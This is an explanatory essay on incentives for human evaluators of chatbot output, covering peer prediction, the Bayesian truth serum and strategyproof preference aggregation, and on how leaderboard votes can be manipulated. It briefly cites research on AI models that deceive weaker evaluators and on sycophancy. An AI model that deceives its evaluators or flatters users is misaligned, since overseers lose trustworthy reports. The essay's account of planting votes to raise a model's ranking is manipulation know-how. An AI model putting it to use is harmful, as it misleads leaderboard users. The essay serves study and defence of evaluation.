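In recent experiments on AI output, paying for accuracy on factual tasks has had small effects. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some. They offered a random half of the participants a bonus of £0.75 if their accuracy was in the top 10%. The bonus did not make people more accurate.

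The bonus was a weak incentive. A participant with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence from it, less than 4% of the £1.95 that everyone earned for the task. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already trying and that the task was hard. Participants caught 82% of the errors that involved a wrong digit but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules, which a bonus doesn't teach.

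People's attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured a week earlier for about half of the participants, did predict accuracy. Sceptics caught more of the planted errors than people who liked automation. A liking for automation, like a habit of missing sarcasm, can cause lasting differences between evaluators that are mistakes. These shouldn't count as genuine disagreement, even if they persist when evaluators are paid.

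In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, Prolific workers judged whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. The researchers concentrated on 280 sentences that their own AI fact-checker was unsure about. Workers in one group could double their hourly pay by completing at least six ratings and getting 80% of them right. That group's accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 67.3% for a group without the bonus, a difference well within what chance could produce.

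The bonus may have helped on the harder sentences. Where the AI fact-checker was wrong, accuracy was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and was one of many comparisons. Among workers who saw evidence gathered by the AI, the bonus made no significant difference to accuracy, but the groups offered a bonus took part a week later than those without one, so timing could have hidden a small effect.

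The bonus rule also rewarded people for stopping early. Someone who is right 67% of the time has a 36% chance of getting at least five out of six ratings right, but only a 12% chance of getting at least 20 out of 25. A worker who understood this would do six ratings slowly and stop, which may improve accuracy but gives the client fewer ratings.

*ChatBench* (2025), in which people answered questions alone or with a chatbot's help, offers weaker evidence in favour of bonuses. The researchers ran one pilot without a bonus and a later one with a small bonus for correct answers. Accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 combinations of mathematics dataset, AI model and way of answering. If the combinations were independent and the bonus had no effect, a result at least that favourable would occur about 3% of the time. But the combinations weren't independent, and the researchers did not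 assign people to the two pilots at random. The participants were also solving problems rather than judging a chatbot's replies.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly varied evaluators' pay on a subjective question, such as which of two chatbot replies is better or how offensive a reply is. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* comes close. It had 90 paid evaluators compare AI responses, but it varied the type of gold question, not the pay. Evaluators who got all the realistic gold questions right did better on the other items than those who didn't, and this gap was larger than with gold questions that simply told people which answer to choose. This shows which questions identify good evaluators, but we still don't know how much of the disagreement over chatbot replies would disappear if everyone had a reason to read them.

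### Rewards that change the answer

The workers who drew too many boxes show that payment can bias answers as well as improve them. It does so whenever one answer earns more than another, and the same bias can arise without money when one answer takes less work. In half of Beck and colleagues' groups, anyone who marked a figure as wrong also had to enter the right one. People in those groups marked fewer figures as wrong and let more errors through. Evaluators who must write a reason for choosing A or B, but not for declaring a tie, have a similar motive to declare ties. Requiring a reason for every answer removes most of that motive.

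Paying evaluators to match each other is riskier because it can suppress genuine disagreement. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, found that Mechanical Turk workers were most accurate when their pay depended on anticipating fellow workers' answers. That works when the most predictable answer is also the right one. But suppose 60% of evaluators prefer A to B on a question of taste, and each earns a bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague. Answering A wins the bonus 60% of the time and B only 40%, so a person who prefers B gives up a third of the expected bonus by answering honestly. If everyone in the minority switches, agreement rises to 100%, and a team that expected payment to remove only careless disagreement would wrongly conclude that all the disagreement had been careless.

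A bonus for consistency rewards evaluators for agreeing with their own earlier answers, so it doesn't pressure those in the minority to answer like the majority. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring evaluators by this self-agreement, because preferences differ too much for an expert's answers to be a fair standard, and they analyse bonuses based on it. But an evaluator who always chooses the longer reply is perfectly consistent, even when the replies swap sides, and finishes much faster than one who reads them. A team that pays for consistency also can't use it to measure whether payment worked, because evaluators who know about the bonus will try to remember their earlier choices.

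A bonus for answering gold questions correctly can become a weaker incentive as a team adds more questions. Suppose an evaluator earns the bonus by getting at least 80% of the gold questions right. With ten questions, someone who is right 95% of the time earns it 99% of the time, and someone who slackens to 85% earns it 82% of the time. With 100 questions, the chances are almost 100% and about 93%, so slackening lowers the chance of a bonus by less. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* analyses this problem mathematically. More questions measure effort more precisely, but evaluators who know how the test works can reduce their effort until they are only just above the pass mark. To keep them at 95% accuracy, the team has to raise the pass mark as it adds questions.

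Any bonus for accuracy also gives people a reason to consult a chatbot, a risk *ChatBench* considered before introducing its own bonus. In the 60/40 example, suppose payment leads 20% of evaluators to stop flipping a coin and start copying a chatbot that always prefers A. Repeat consistency rises from 0.85 to 0.95, as it would if they had started reading, but the vote for A rises to 67% instead of the 59% that reading would produce. Removing the remaining coin-flippers gives a corrected share of 69% for the paid group and 60% for the unpaid group. This difference shows that payment did more than make people careful, though it would not appear if the chatbot's choices also split 60/40.

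## Rewarding honesty when there is no answer key

A bonus for right answers works when someone can check the facts. On a matter of opinion, the only "right" answer is whatever the client or the majority prefers, so the bonus pays evaluators to guess that preference. A truth-telling incentive is a payment rule meant to avoid this problem by letting evaluators expect to earn the most when they answer honestly, even though nobody has an answer key.

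Paying evaluators to match each other doesn't ensure honest answers. The following example uses numbers from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004). Suppose half of a chatbot's replies are good and half are mediocre. If 85% of evaluators find a good reply helpful and 45% find a mediocre one helpful, the average is 65%. An evaluator who finds a reply unhelpful has reason to think it is mediocre, and now sees a 54% chance, down from 65%, that the next person will find it helpful.

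But 54% is still more than half, so an evaluator who earns $1 for matching the next person can expect 54 cents on average for answering "helpful" and 46 cents for answering honestly. Once everyone reasons this way, they answer "helpful" for every reply. All the evaluators then collect the full dollar, and the client learns nothing about the replies.

### Paying for a good forecast

Miller and colleagues proposed a different rule, called peer prediction. The client uses each evaluator's answer to forecast what another evaluator will say, and pays for the accuracy of the forecast. In the example, the forecasts are:

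| Evaluator's answer | Chance that the other person says "helpful" | Chance that the other person says "unhelpful" |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" | 71% | 29% |
| "Unhelpful" | 54% | 46% |

The score is the natural logarithm of the chance that the forecast gave to the other person's actual answer. People do best under this formula when the forecast matches what they really believe. The evaluator who found the reply unhelpful believes in the 54/46 forecast, so the two possible answers have these expected scores:

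"unhelpful" (honest): 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

"helpful" (a lie): 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

Answering honestly pays more if the other person is also honest. The client can add a constant to make the payments positive, or multiply them to make them larger, without changing which answer pays the most.

However, the incentive to read is weak. In this example, reading every reply and answering honestly scores −0.632 on average, while answering "helpful" without reading scores −0.656. To make reading worth an extra 10 cents, the client would have to pay about $4.15 per point. The payment for a single answer could then vary by about $3.75, depending on a stranger's answer. Miller and colleagues suggest scoring each person against several others and paying the average, which removes some of the luck.

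The client also has to know the 85% and 45% figures in advance, which Miller and colleagues would estimate from past ratings. If evaluators differ in taste, the client needs separate figures for each type of evaluator.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT published a rule that doesn't require the client to know these figures. Under the Bayesian truth serum, evaluators give their own answer and also predict what share of people will give each answer. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page lists artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts among its applications. The score has two parts:

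information score = ln (actual share who gave the evaluator's answer / average predicted share)

forecast score = α × sum over all answers of [actual share × ln (evaluator's predicted share / actual share)]

The average in the first part is a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the predictions. The second part is 0 for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, and the positive number α sets its weight.

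Suppose 40% of evaluators hold a view that everyone predicted only 25% would hold. The 40% get an information score of ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. The majority's answer was less common than predicted, so it scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. With α = 1, predicting 25% lowers each person's score by 0.05, whereas predicting 10% would have lowered it by 0.31. The rule rewards answers that are more common than people expected, whether or not they are minority answers. If everyone had predicted an even split, the 40% would have scored −0.22 and the majority 0.18.

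Honest answers have higher expected scores because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. In the chatbot example, evaluators who find a reply unhelpful expect 46% of others to agree, while those who find it helpful expect 29% to call it unhelpful. Both groups therefore expect their own answer to be more common than evaluators predict on average. In a very large group, someone who found the reply unhelpful expects an information score of 0.15 for saying so and −0.19 for lying. Someone who found it helpful expects 0.04 for honesty and −0.34 for lying.

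These are averages, so an honest person can still score badly. If the reply is good, only 15% of evaluators find it unhelpful, and their honest answer scores −0.73. A team therefore can't use the score to detect lies. In the 40/60 case, discarding everyone with a negative score would remove the honest majority.

### When honesty stops paying

The serum's guarantee assumes a large group. In a group of five, each person's answer makes up a fifth of the actual shares. If three of the other four people chose A and one chose B, the fifth person can raise A's share by a third, from 60% to 80%, or double B's, from 20% to 40%. The formula above then gives the rarer answer an advantage for a reason unrelated to honesty. Witkowski and Parkes published a version for small groups in 2012.

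The rule also assumes that evaluators start with the same beliefs about how opinion is likely to divide, and that their beliefs then differ only because of their own reactions. A doctor who notices a dangerous error in a reply may expect only 15% of evaluators to reject it, because lay people will miss the error. If the doctor thinks the others will predict a 25% rejection rate, rejecting the reply has an expected score of about ln(0.15/0.25) = −0.51 and accepting it about ln(0.85/0.75) = 0.13, so the rule rewards the best-informed evaluator for hiding the error.

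Finally, an evaluator's opinion has to be informative about other people's. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes two conditions Prelec identified under which the gap in score between honest and deceptive answers shrinks towards zero. One is that people already know how opinion divides. If everyone knows that 40% prefer short replies and predicts 40%, every answer scores ln 1 = 0, whether or not it is honest. The other is that people give the same answer for different reasons. Two people may reject a reply, one for its tone and one for a factual mistake, and so draw different conclusions about how many others will reject it.

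The first condition seriously limits the serum's usefulness to teams that study disagreement. The serum gives people the least incentive to answer honestly when tastes are divided in familiar ways, which is where a team may most want to know how many people are on each side.

### Agreeing on an answer in advance

Peer prediction makes honesty the best choice for an evaluator who believes the others are honest. But it also has other equilibria, meaning situations in which nobody gains by changing only their own answer. In an uninformative equilibrium, the answers don't depend on the items. If all evaluators in the chatbot example always say "helpful", each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34 without reading anything, well above the −0.63 that honest readers average.

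Miller and colleagues suggest charging each evaluator's payment to another evaluator, so that the group as a whole can't profit from collusion. They also suggest choosing who is scored against whom only after the evaluators have submitted their answers.

In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed comparing answers across several items. Two evaluators each judge several replies, at least one of them in common. They gain a point if they give the same answer to a shared reply, and lose a point if one person's answer to a second reply matches the other's answer to a third. They don't know which replies will serve which purpose. With the same numbers as before, the average scores are:

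| What everyone does | Agreement on the same reply | Agreement on different replies | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and answers honestly | 62.5% | 54.5% | 0.08 |
| Always says "helpful" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |

This also removes the original reason to lie. An evaluator who found a reply unhelpful and says so has a 46% chance of matching another person's answer on that reply, compared with 35% on an unrelated one, so the honest answer gains 0.11 on average. Saying "helpful" instead loses 0.11 on average, because the chance of a match is 54% on that reply and 65% on an unrelated one.

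Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the method to questions with more than two answers. On a five-point scale, one careful person may give a 4 where another gives a 5, and counting this as plain disagreement can make honesty unprofitable. Their rule, Correlated Agreement, first compares how often each pair of answers occurs together with how often it would by chance:

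Δ(i, j) = P(one person says i and the other says j) − P(i) × P(j)

Any pair of answers with a positive Δ, meaning that they occur together more often than chance, counts as a match. If 4s and 5s are such a pair, an evaluator who gives a 4 gains a point when the other evaluator gives a 5. The client needs to know only the sign of each Δ, and can estimate it from the answers if there are many items. Shnayder and colleagues proved that no joint strategy earns more points than honesty, and that answering without looking at the items earns fewer.

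Some dishonest strategies can still earn as much as honesty. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) restates the condition for honesty to be strictly best, which is that no two answers have the same pattern of signs. If 4 and 5 match the same set of answers, an evaluator can report every 5 as a 4 and lose nothing. The client then can't rely on the difference between a 4 and a 5.

### Shortcuts and opposing tastes

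Evaluators can also agree by using a shortcut whose answer varies from item to item. Suppose they compare pairs of replies, and the longer reply is on the left half the time. If everyone picks the longer one, they agree on every shared pair and on half of the unrelated ones, for a score of 0.5. Honest readers who agree on 70% of pairs score only 0.2. Copying answers from the same chatbot would work as well. Shnayder and colleagues cite a proposal to check some answers against known ones, but a question of taste may have no known answer.

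A more basic failure occurs when evaluators' tastes consistently differ. Suppose 70% of evaluators always prefer the longer reply and 30% always prefer the shorter one. A member of the minority who answers honestly matches a random colleague on 30% of shared pairs and 50% of unrelated ones, scoring −0.2. Switching to the longer reply would raise the score to 0.2.

Under the multi-task rule, this minority therefore earns more by lying, just as it would under a bonus for agreement. Honest people in the chatbot example differed because they had received different evidence about the same reply, but here they want different things, and their answers differ predictably on every pair. A client could avoid the problem by comparing each person only with like-minded colleagues, but would first have to identify the groups.

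### Asking psychologists about misconduct

The best-known test of the serum's effect on honesty is a 2012 study by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities and asked whether they had ever used each of ten questionable research practices. Of the 2,155 who responded, a third didn't finish. Respondents also estimated how many of their colleagues had used each practice and how many of those would admit it.

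The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay people according to their scores. Instead, they promised to donate to a charity of each respondent's choice. In one group, the size of the donation depended on the respondent's truth-serum score. The researchers gave this group a link to Prelec's article and said that the scoring system rewarded truthful answers, but did not explain the formula. They told the control group only that they would make a donation.

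| Practice | Admitted it, control group | Admitted it, truth-serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to report everything they had measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Failing to report all the conditions of an experiment | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Reporting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted | 15.6% | 22.5% |
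| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Across the nine practices other than falsification, the average admission rate rose from 33.0% to 36.6%. Only the increases for early stopping and unexpected findings were statistically significant after a correction for testing ten practices. John and colleagues also found that the serum had more effect on practices that respondents considered less defensible, as would be expected if people were hiding those more. But this relationship was much weaker, and no longer significant, without the question on falsifying data, which few people admitted to.

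The experiment tests what happens when people hear that a formula rewards honesty. It can't show whether the formula actually rewards honesty, because respondents hadn't learned how it worked. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of more than 25 such rules, calls this approach "intimidation". It also objects that respondents weren't told that the serum makes honesty worthwhile only if everyone else is honest. A third group urged to be truthful, but with a fixed donation, would have helped separate the effect of the incentive from that of the request.

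The study also had no record of what respondents had done. Higher admission rates probably mean more honesty, since few psychologists have a reason to confess to something they haven't done.

### Learning to coordinate

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested peer prediction in a game where the researchers knew the honest answer. Mechanical Turk workers played children visiting a house on Halloween. Each house gives out M&M's or gummy bears. One kind of house gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and the players don't know which kind they are visiting. Each player secretly receives a sweet and tells a clown which type it was, and the clown pays the players based on what everyone says.

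Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds together and saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. They earned a bonus equal to their average reward. The groups played about 100 games under each of four payment rules, and honesty was an equilibrium under all four.

| Payment rule | Average reward if all are honest | Reward if all say "M&M's" | Games that ended with players coordinating on fixed answers |
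|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 | 46%, all on M&M's |
| Matching on either sweet pays the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36%, all on gummy bears |
| Unanimity pays less than breaking ranks | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5%, three against one |
| Unanimity pays very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2%, all on M&M's |

Few games ended with everyone honest under the first two rules, and none did under the last two. The last two rules discouraged players from coordinating, but not from lying. Only 16% to 20% of players under these rules were honest throughout, and many switched between answers with no clear pattern, perhaps because the payments were hard to understand.

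Another 411 workers played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds of them were honest throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction can do harm when honesty takes no more effort than lying.

The game made coordination easier than most evaluation work does. Players met the same people repeatedly and saw their claims, and the instructions presented misreporting as acceptable. Besides being paid differently, the solo players had nobody to coordinate with. Shnayder and colleagues cite another experiment from 2014 in which uninformative answers were not a problem, perhaps because its questions had many possible answers, which made it harder for participants to settle on the same one.

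The good result for flat pay doesn't apply to work that takes effort. Players saw their sweet without any effort, but an evaluator has to read two replies to form an opinion.

### A formula or a request

Few evaluators will check the mathematics of these rules. Miller and colleagues expected this and suggested that outside experts vouch for the system. The serum also requires a forecast with every answer, and Shnayder and colleagues point out that people are bad at reasoning about probabilities. In the Halloween game, workers were given an 11-page tutorial on the rules, and 79% of those who tried the quiz that followed eventually passed. Understanding the rules didn't make them honest, and it may have helped them find the more profitable strategy.

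If evaluators don't understand the rule, its effect depends on whether they believe the client's statement that honesty pays. Simply asking for honesty might then work as well. In political surveys by Prior and colleagues, asking for accuracy reduced partisan answers about as much as paying for accuracy did.

Studies of what people say they would pay for a product give mixed evidence on the truth serum. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) describes an experiment that compared the serum with a warning that people tend to overstate such amounts. Each removed the overstatement for only one of the goods. Telling people that their answers would have real consequences worked better, producing answers statistically indistinguishable from those of people spending real money. Weaver and Prelec (2013), however, found that the serum did better than a solemn oath to tell the truth.

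*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* finds the evidence for these rules limited and generally weak, and recommends simpler ones. For most teams, asking for honest answers and paying a flat rate seems a better starting point than the serum, as long as they check in other ways that people are reading.

### Bonuses for comparing chatbot replies

Recent proposals for paying preference evaluators mostly try to reward effort rather than honesty. Some tie a bonus to performance on gold questions. Liu and colleagues tie it to how consistently an evaluator answers repeated questions, and they compared this with the more usual method of checking answers against an expert's.

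Suppose careful evaluators choose the more popular reply in each pair 70% of the time, and so does the expert. A careful evaluator then agrees with the expert on 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²). Someone who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs agrees on 56.4%, and it would take thousands of checks to tell the two apart reliably. For three of four real preference datasets, Liu and colleagues calculated that even an ideal expert-based test would need 100 to 500 checks per evaluator, so many that the client might as well pay the experts to do the work. The gap is wider when evaluators are compared with their own earlier answers. If careful people repeat their answers 95% of the time, the person who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs does so 86% of the time.

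They also compared paying evaluators a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark on consistency with paying them more for each consistent answer. Both schemes leave the client worse off than if it could observe effort directly, because evaluators dislike pay that depends partly on luck and want compensation for it. With n repeated items, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the fixed bonus and 1/n for the rising payment. Going from 100 repeated items to 400 would cut the loss to about 44% of its earlier size with the fixed bonus and 25% with the rising payment.

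These results come from mathematics and simulations, not from an experiment in which evaluators could earn either bonus. As with any reward for consistency, evaluators can earn either bonus in full by answering in a fixed pattern or telling the same lie twice.

### Peer prediction between AI models

Some researchers now apply these rules to AI models instead of people. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model by how much its answers help another model, the "expert", predict what other models will say. The aim is to evaluate models that may be more capable than their evaluators and able to deceive them. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses a truth-serum score to train models out of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

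Scoring models this way during training avoids some of the difficulties that arise with people. A model doesn't need to understand the formula or trust the client, because training adjusts it towards whatever scores well. But models trained on similar data may share mistakes, and a shared mistake can help predict other models' answers just as a shared truth does.

### Evaluators who care about the result

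Truth-telling incentives are designed for evaluators who care only about the payment. In the chatbot example, at $4.15 a point, an evaluator who calls an unhelpful reply helpful loses less than 30 cents on average under the peer-prediction rule. An employee who wants the company's model to win would gladly accept that loss. The client can scale up the payments, as Miller and colleagues suggest, but has to guess how much the result is worth to the employee.

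The client can also combine the answers in a way that keeps lying from helping. Economists call a method strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting what they want. Suppose five people say how long a chatbot's replies should be, and their true preferences are 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 words. The average is 200. If the person who wants 300 asks for 800 instead, the average rises to 300, which is what that person wanted. The median, or middle value, is 200 in both cases.

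*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods of training on human preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that evaluators can gain by misreporting their preferences. A single evaluator who does this can make the resulting model substantially misaligned with what people want. But with k evaluators, any fully strategyproof method must, in the worst case, produce a model that does k times worse than the best possible one.

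Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a median-based method that is only approximately strategyproof. Where data are scarce, it cautiously estimates how much people would like a response. If the data cover enough of the possible responses, the resulting model approaches the best possible one as the numbers of evaluators and answers grow.

A median limits one person's influence, but it offers less protection against a group. If two planted evaluators joined the five and both asked for 800 words, the median would rise from 200 to 250. Six planted evaluators would raise it to 800.

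## Manipulated votes on leaderboards and in public consultations

Public leaderboards and government consultations are open to anyone and don't pay participants, so payment rules can't protect them from manipulation. Their organisers need other ways to tell whether many matching votes or responses come from different people who agree or from one person submitting them all.

### How Arena checks its votes

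According to Arena's FAQ, only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count towards the ranking, and the site draws a new pair of models after every vote. People can vote as often as they like.

In September 2025 the company, then called LMArena, updated its rules for the companies whose models it ranks. These companies may test several versions of a model on the site before releasing one. If a company tests ten equally good versions and releases the one with the highest score, part of that score is luck. Arena therefore marks the score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes.

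Neither the FAQ nor the policy describes any checks on voters. Zhao and colleagues listed several that Arena used in 2024. Arena tried to block bots with outside services, limited the daily votes from each network address, removed the most frequently repeated prompts, and compared each address's votes with past voting patterns. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on further defences, including a login. Arena may have good reason not to publish the details, but without them outsiders can't judge how well the checks work in 2026.

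### Careless, planted and arbitrary votes

Zhao and colleagues took about 55,000 public Arena votes on 64 models and treated them as the true opinions of careful voters. They then replaced a share of the votes and recalculated the ranking for three models. In one simulation, the replacements were random, to represent visitors who vote without reading. In the other, they favoured the model whose ranking was being recalculated.

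| Model | Original place | With 10% random votes | With 10% planted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |

Random votes moved two of the three models by five places, one up and one down. Planted votes raised all three, by four to eleven places. (Zhao and colleagues give the largest rise as nine, but going from 39th to 28th is eleven.)

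Planted and random votes affect a ranking differently. If a model wins half its comparisons and a tenth of its votes are replaced with votes planted in its favour, it wins 55% (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1), which adds about 35 points on the chess scale. If that tenth is replaced with random votes instead, the model still wins 50%. Random votes narrow leads but don't, on average, reverse them, so the moves of five places were probably due to chance. Llama-2-13b-chat's results support this, since it fell two places when 5% of the votes were random and rose five when 10% were.

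Nobody knows what share of Arena's real votes is careless, so the 10% is only an assumption. Zhao and colleagues showed that a program could get past the site's checks. In October 2024, their program submitted 100 votes to the live site, all ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

To find out how much careful people agree, they also recruited four computer science students with an interest in language technology, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students compared pairs of models' answers to open-ended questions such as "How can the education system be improved?", judging the thesis, organisation, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style. Across the 20 combinations of model pair and criterion, kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 and averaged 0.06, barely better than chance.

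Zhao and colleagues call votes on such questions arbitrary. Some may instead have been genuine disagreements, because the students could have applied different but consistent standards. No student judged the same pair twice, so the study can't show which votes were arbitrary and which were genuine disagreements.

An agreement filter can't identify careless voters on open-ended questions, and a manipulator who asks only such questions can hide among honest people who disagree. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each voter's overall ranking of the models instead, because people who disagree about single replies often agree about which models are better. This method needs many votes per person. If careful voters choose the stronger model 60% of the time and careless ones 50%, a test that wrongly flags 5% of careful voters needs about 150 votes from each person to catch 80% of the careless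 ones.

Zhao and colleagues don't want to discard arbitrary votes. If the leading models answer most real questions about equally well, a nearly even vote is the correct result.

### How many planted votes it takes

Huang, Nasr and colleagues used an offline copy of Arena to estimate that about a thousand votes could noticeably change its ranking. Hiding the models' names offered little protection, because the researchers could tell with more than 95% accuracy which model had written a reply. Their figures apply to a site without bot protection and other defences. They calculate that such defences would make manipulation substantially more expensive.

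A newer study, *Leaderboard Hacking* by Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), seems to suggest that manipulation takes far more votes. They used a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, and could often raise a model two or three places with fewer than 2,000 planted votes, less than 2% of the total. With up to 10,000, they raised some models by as much as 20 places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. They put Arena's text leaderboard at more than 5 million votes, and 2% of that would be about 100,000.

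The two estimates are closer than they look, because Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues assumed that the manipulator votes on random pairs of models. Most of those pairs don't include the favoured model, so most votes help it only indirectly, by lowering its rivals' scores. With about 300 models on the site and every pair equally likely, only about 670 of the 100,000 votes would involve the favoured model (100,000 × 2/300). That is the same order of magnitude as the thousand votes in the earlier study, where the manipulator voted only on comparisons that included the target model. A manipulator can do this by skipping all other comparisons, which explains why Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues recommend that leaderboards stop people from viewing many comparisons without voting on them.

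The total number of votes on a leaderboard gives less protection to new models, which have few votes of their own. Suppose a model has won 2,500 of 5,000 comparisons against equally strong opponents. Another 100 wins would raise its score by about 7 points. If it had won 25,000 of 50,000, the same 100 wins would raise its score by 0.7 points. On Arena's text leaderboard in late November 2026, a gain of seven points would have moved a model up about two places near the top and about seven places between tenth and thirtieth.

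None of these studies reports catching anyone manipulating the real ranking. Their results are calculations of what planted votes could do, and Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues deliberately avoided interfering with the live site.

### Honest votes on chosen questions

A manipulator can also raise a model's ranking with honest votes, by asking only the kind of question that the model answers well. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues simulated this by adding up to 10,000 copies of real votes on prompts in a single language. One model rose from 33rd to 18th, and some changed rank after only 500 extra votes. Choosing prompts by type, such as mathematics or creative writing, raised models by up to 14 places.

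No test of sincerity or effort would catch these votes, because each one is the answer a careful person would give. Only the mix of questions is unusual. An honest change in the audience can have the same effect, for example if a newspaper in one country recommends the site to its readers.

Leaderboards could sort prompts into groups and give each group equal weight, as Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues propose. This limits the effect of a flood of prompts in one language but makes small groups more attractive to manipulate. If 60,000 votes in English and 200 in another language carry the same total weight, each vote in the smaller group counts 300 times as much.

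The companies that submit models can also affect the ranking. A company that wants model A to overtake model B can add copies of a third model that usually beats B but loses to A, which lowers B's score relative to A's. In the simulations, adding ten copies of the most useful model raised some models by up to 15 places. Giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models reduced the maximum gain to 8 places, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Combining added models with selected prompts raised one model by 45 places. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues know of no leaderboard with protections against either method.

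### Two votes that decided first place

Even without manipulation, a ranking can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues from MIT and IBM looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two changed the top model, and removing three changed which models were in the top five.

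In both of the removed votes, one of the two leading models had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such losses carry a lot of weight in the Bradley-Terry model, where each vote pulls a model's score up or down by the difference between the actual result and the predicted one:

pull on the score = result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) − predicted chance of winning

If a model has a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, a win raises its score by only 0.05, while a loss lowers it by 0.95. A loss to an equally strong model lowers it by 0.5.

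Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters behind upsets like these may have misclicked or not been paying attention. But a model with a 95% chance of winning should lose one comparison in 20 even if every voter is careful, so deleting upsets would remove honest votes and exaggerate the lead of the strongest models.

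The ranking was this fragile because the top two models were almost tied and the researchers searched for the votes that mattered most, so the fragility isn't evidence of manipulation. Removing two votes at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. An election won by a single vote is just as fragile, even if every voter was honest. Huang, Shen and colleagues also applied their method to basketball and found that removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team, which doesn't suggest that the games were fixed.

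| Ranking | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (human judges) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench was much more robust than the others. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest this is because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, which makes clear gaps between them more likely.

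A ranking can be manipulated even if removing a few votes doesn't change it. If someone planted enough votes to put a model far ahead, removing two of them would make no difference.

### Votes during ordinary conversations

Scale's Showdown leaderboards collect votes from people who are already using a chatbot for their own purposes. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the version for spoken conversations. Users talk to a model of their choice on Scale's chat platform. On fewer than 5% of voice prompts, they receive a second response from another model and choose between the two. The platform doesn't offer comparisons on very short prompts or on filler such as "okay" and "thanks".

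When the responses are spoken, users must listen to at least three seconds of each before they can vote. They then say whether the losing model misheard them, gave a poor answer or sounded worse, and can add a reason in their own words. These explanations don't affect the scores, but they could help Scale recognise careless votes.

This design makes mass voting slow. At one comparison for every 20 prompts, a manipulator would need about 20,000 prompts to cast a thousand votes. However, one of the two responses always comes from the model the user has selected, so a manipulator could make sure that a favoured model appeared in every comparison. Scale tries to stop users from recognising the selected model by giving it a different voice.

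Gosai, Gu and colleagues also estimated how much users favour the model they had been talking to, and found almost no effect. This suggests loyalty doesn't distort the ranking much overall, but an average over all users could easily hide a small group of planted voters.

### A consultation with 90,835 automated responses

In late 2023 the UK government asked the public about its plans to phase out the sale of tobacco and reduce vaping among young people. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* reports that 118,756 responses arrived in eight weeks. Officials concluded that automated programs had submitted 90,835 of them, or 76%. They analysed the remaining 27,921.

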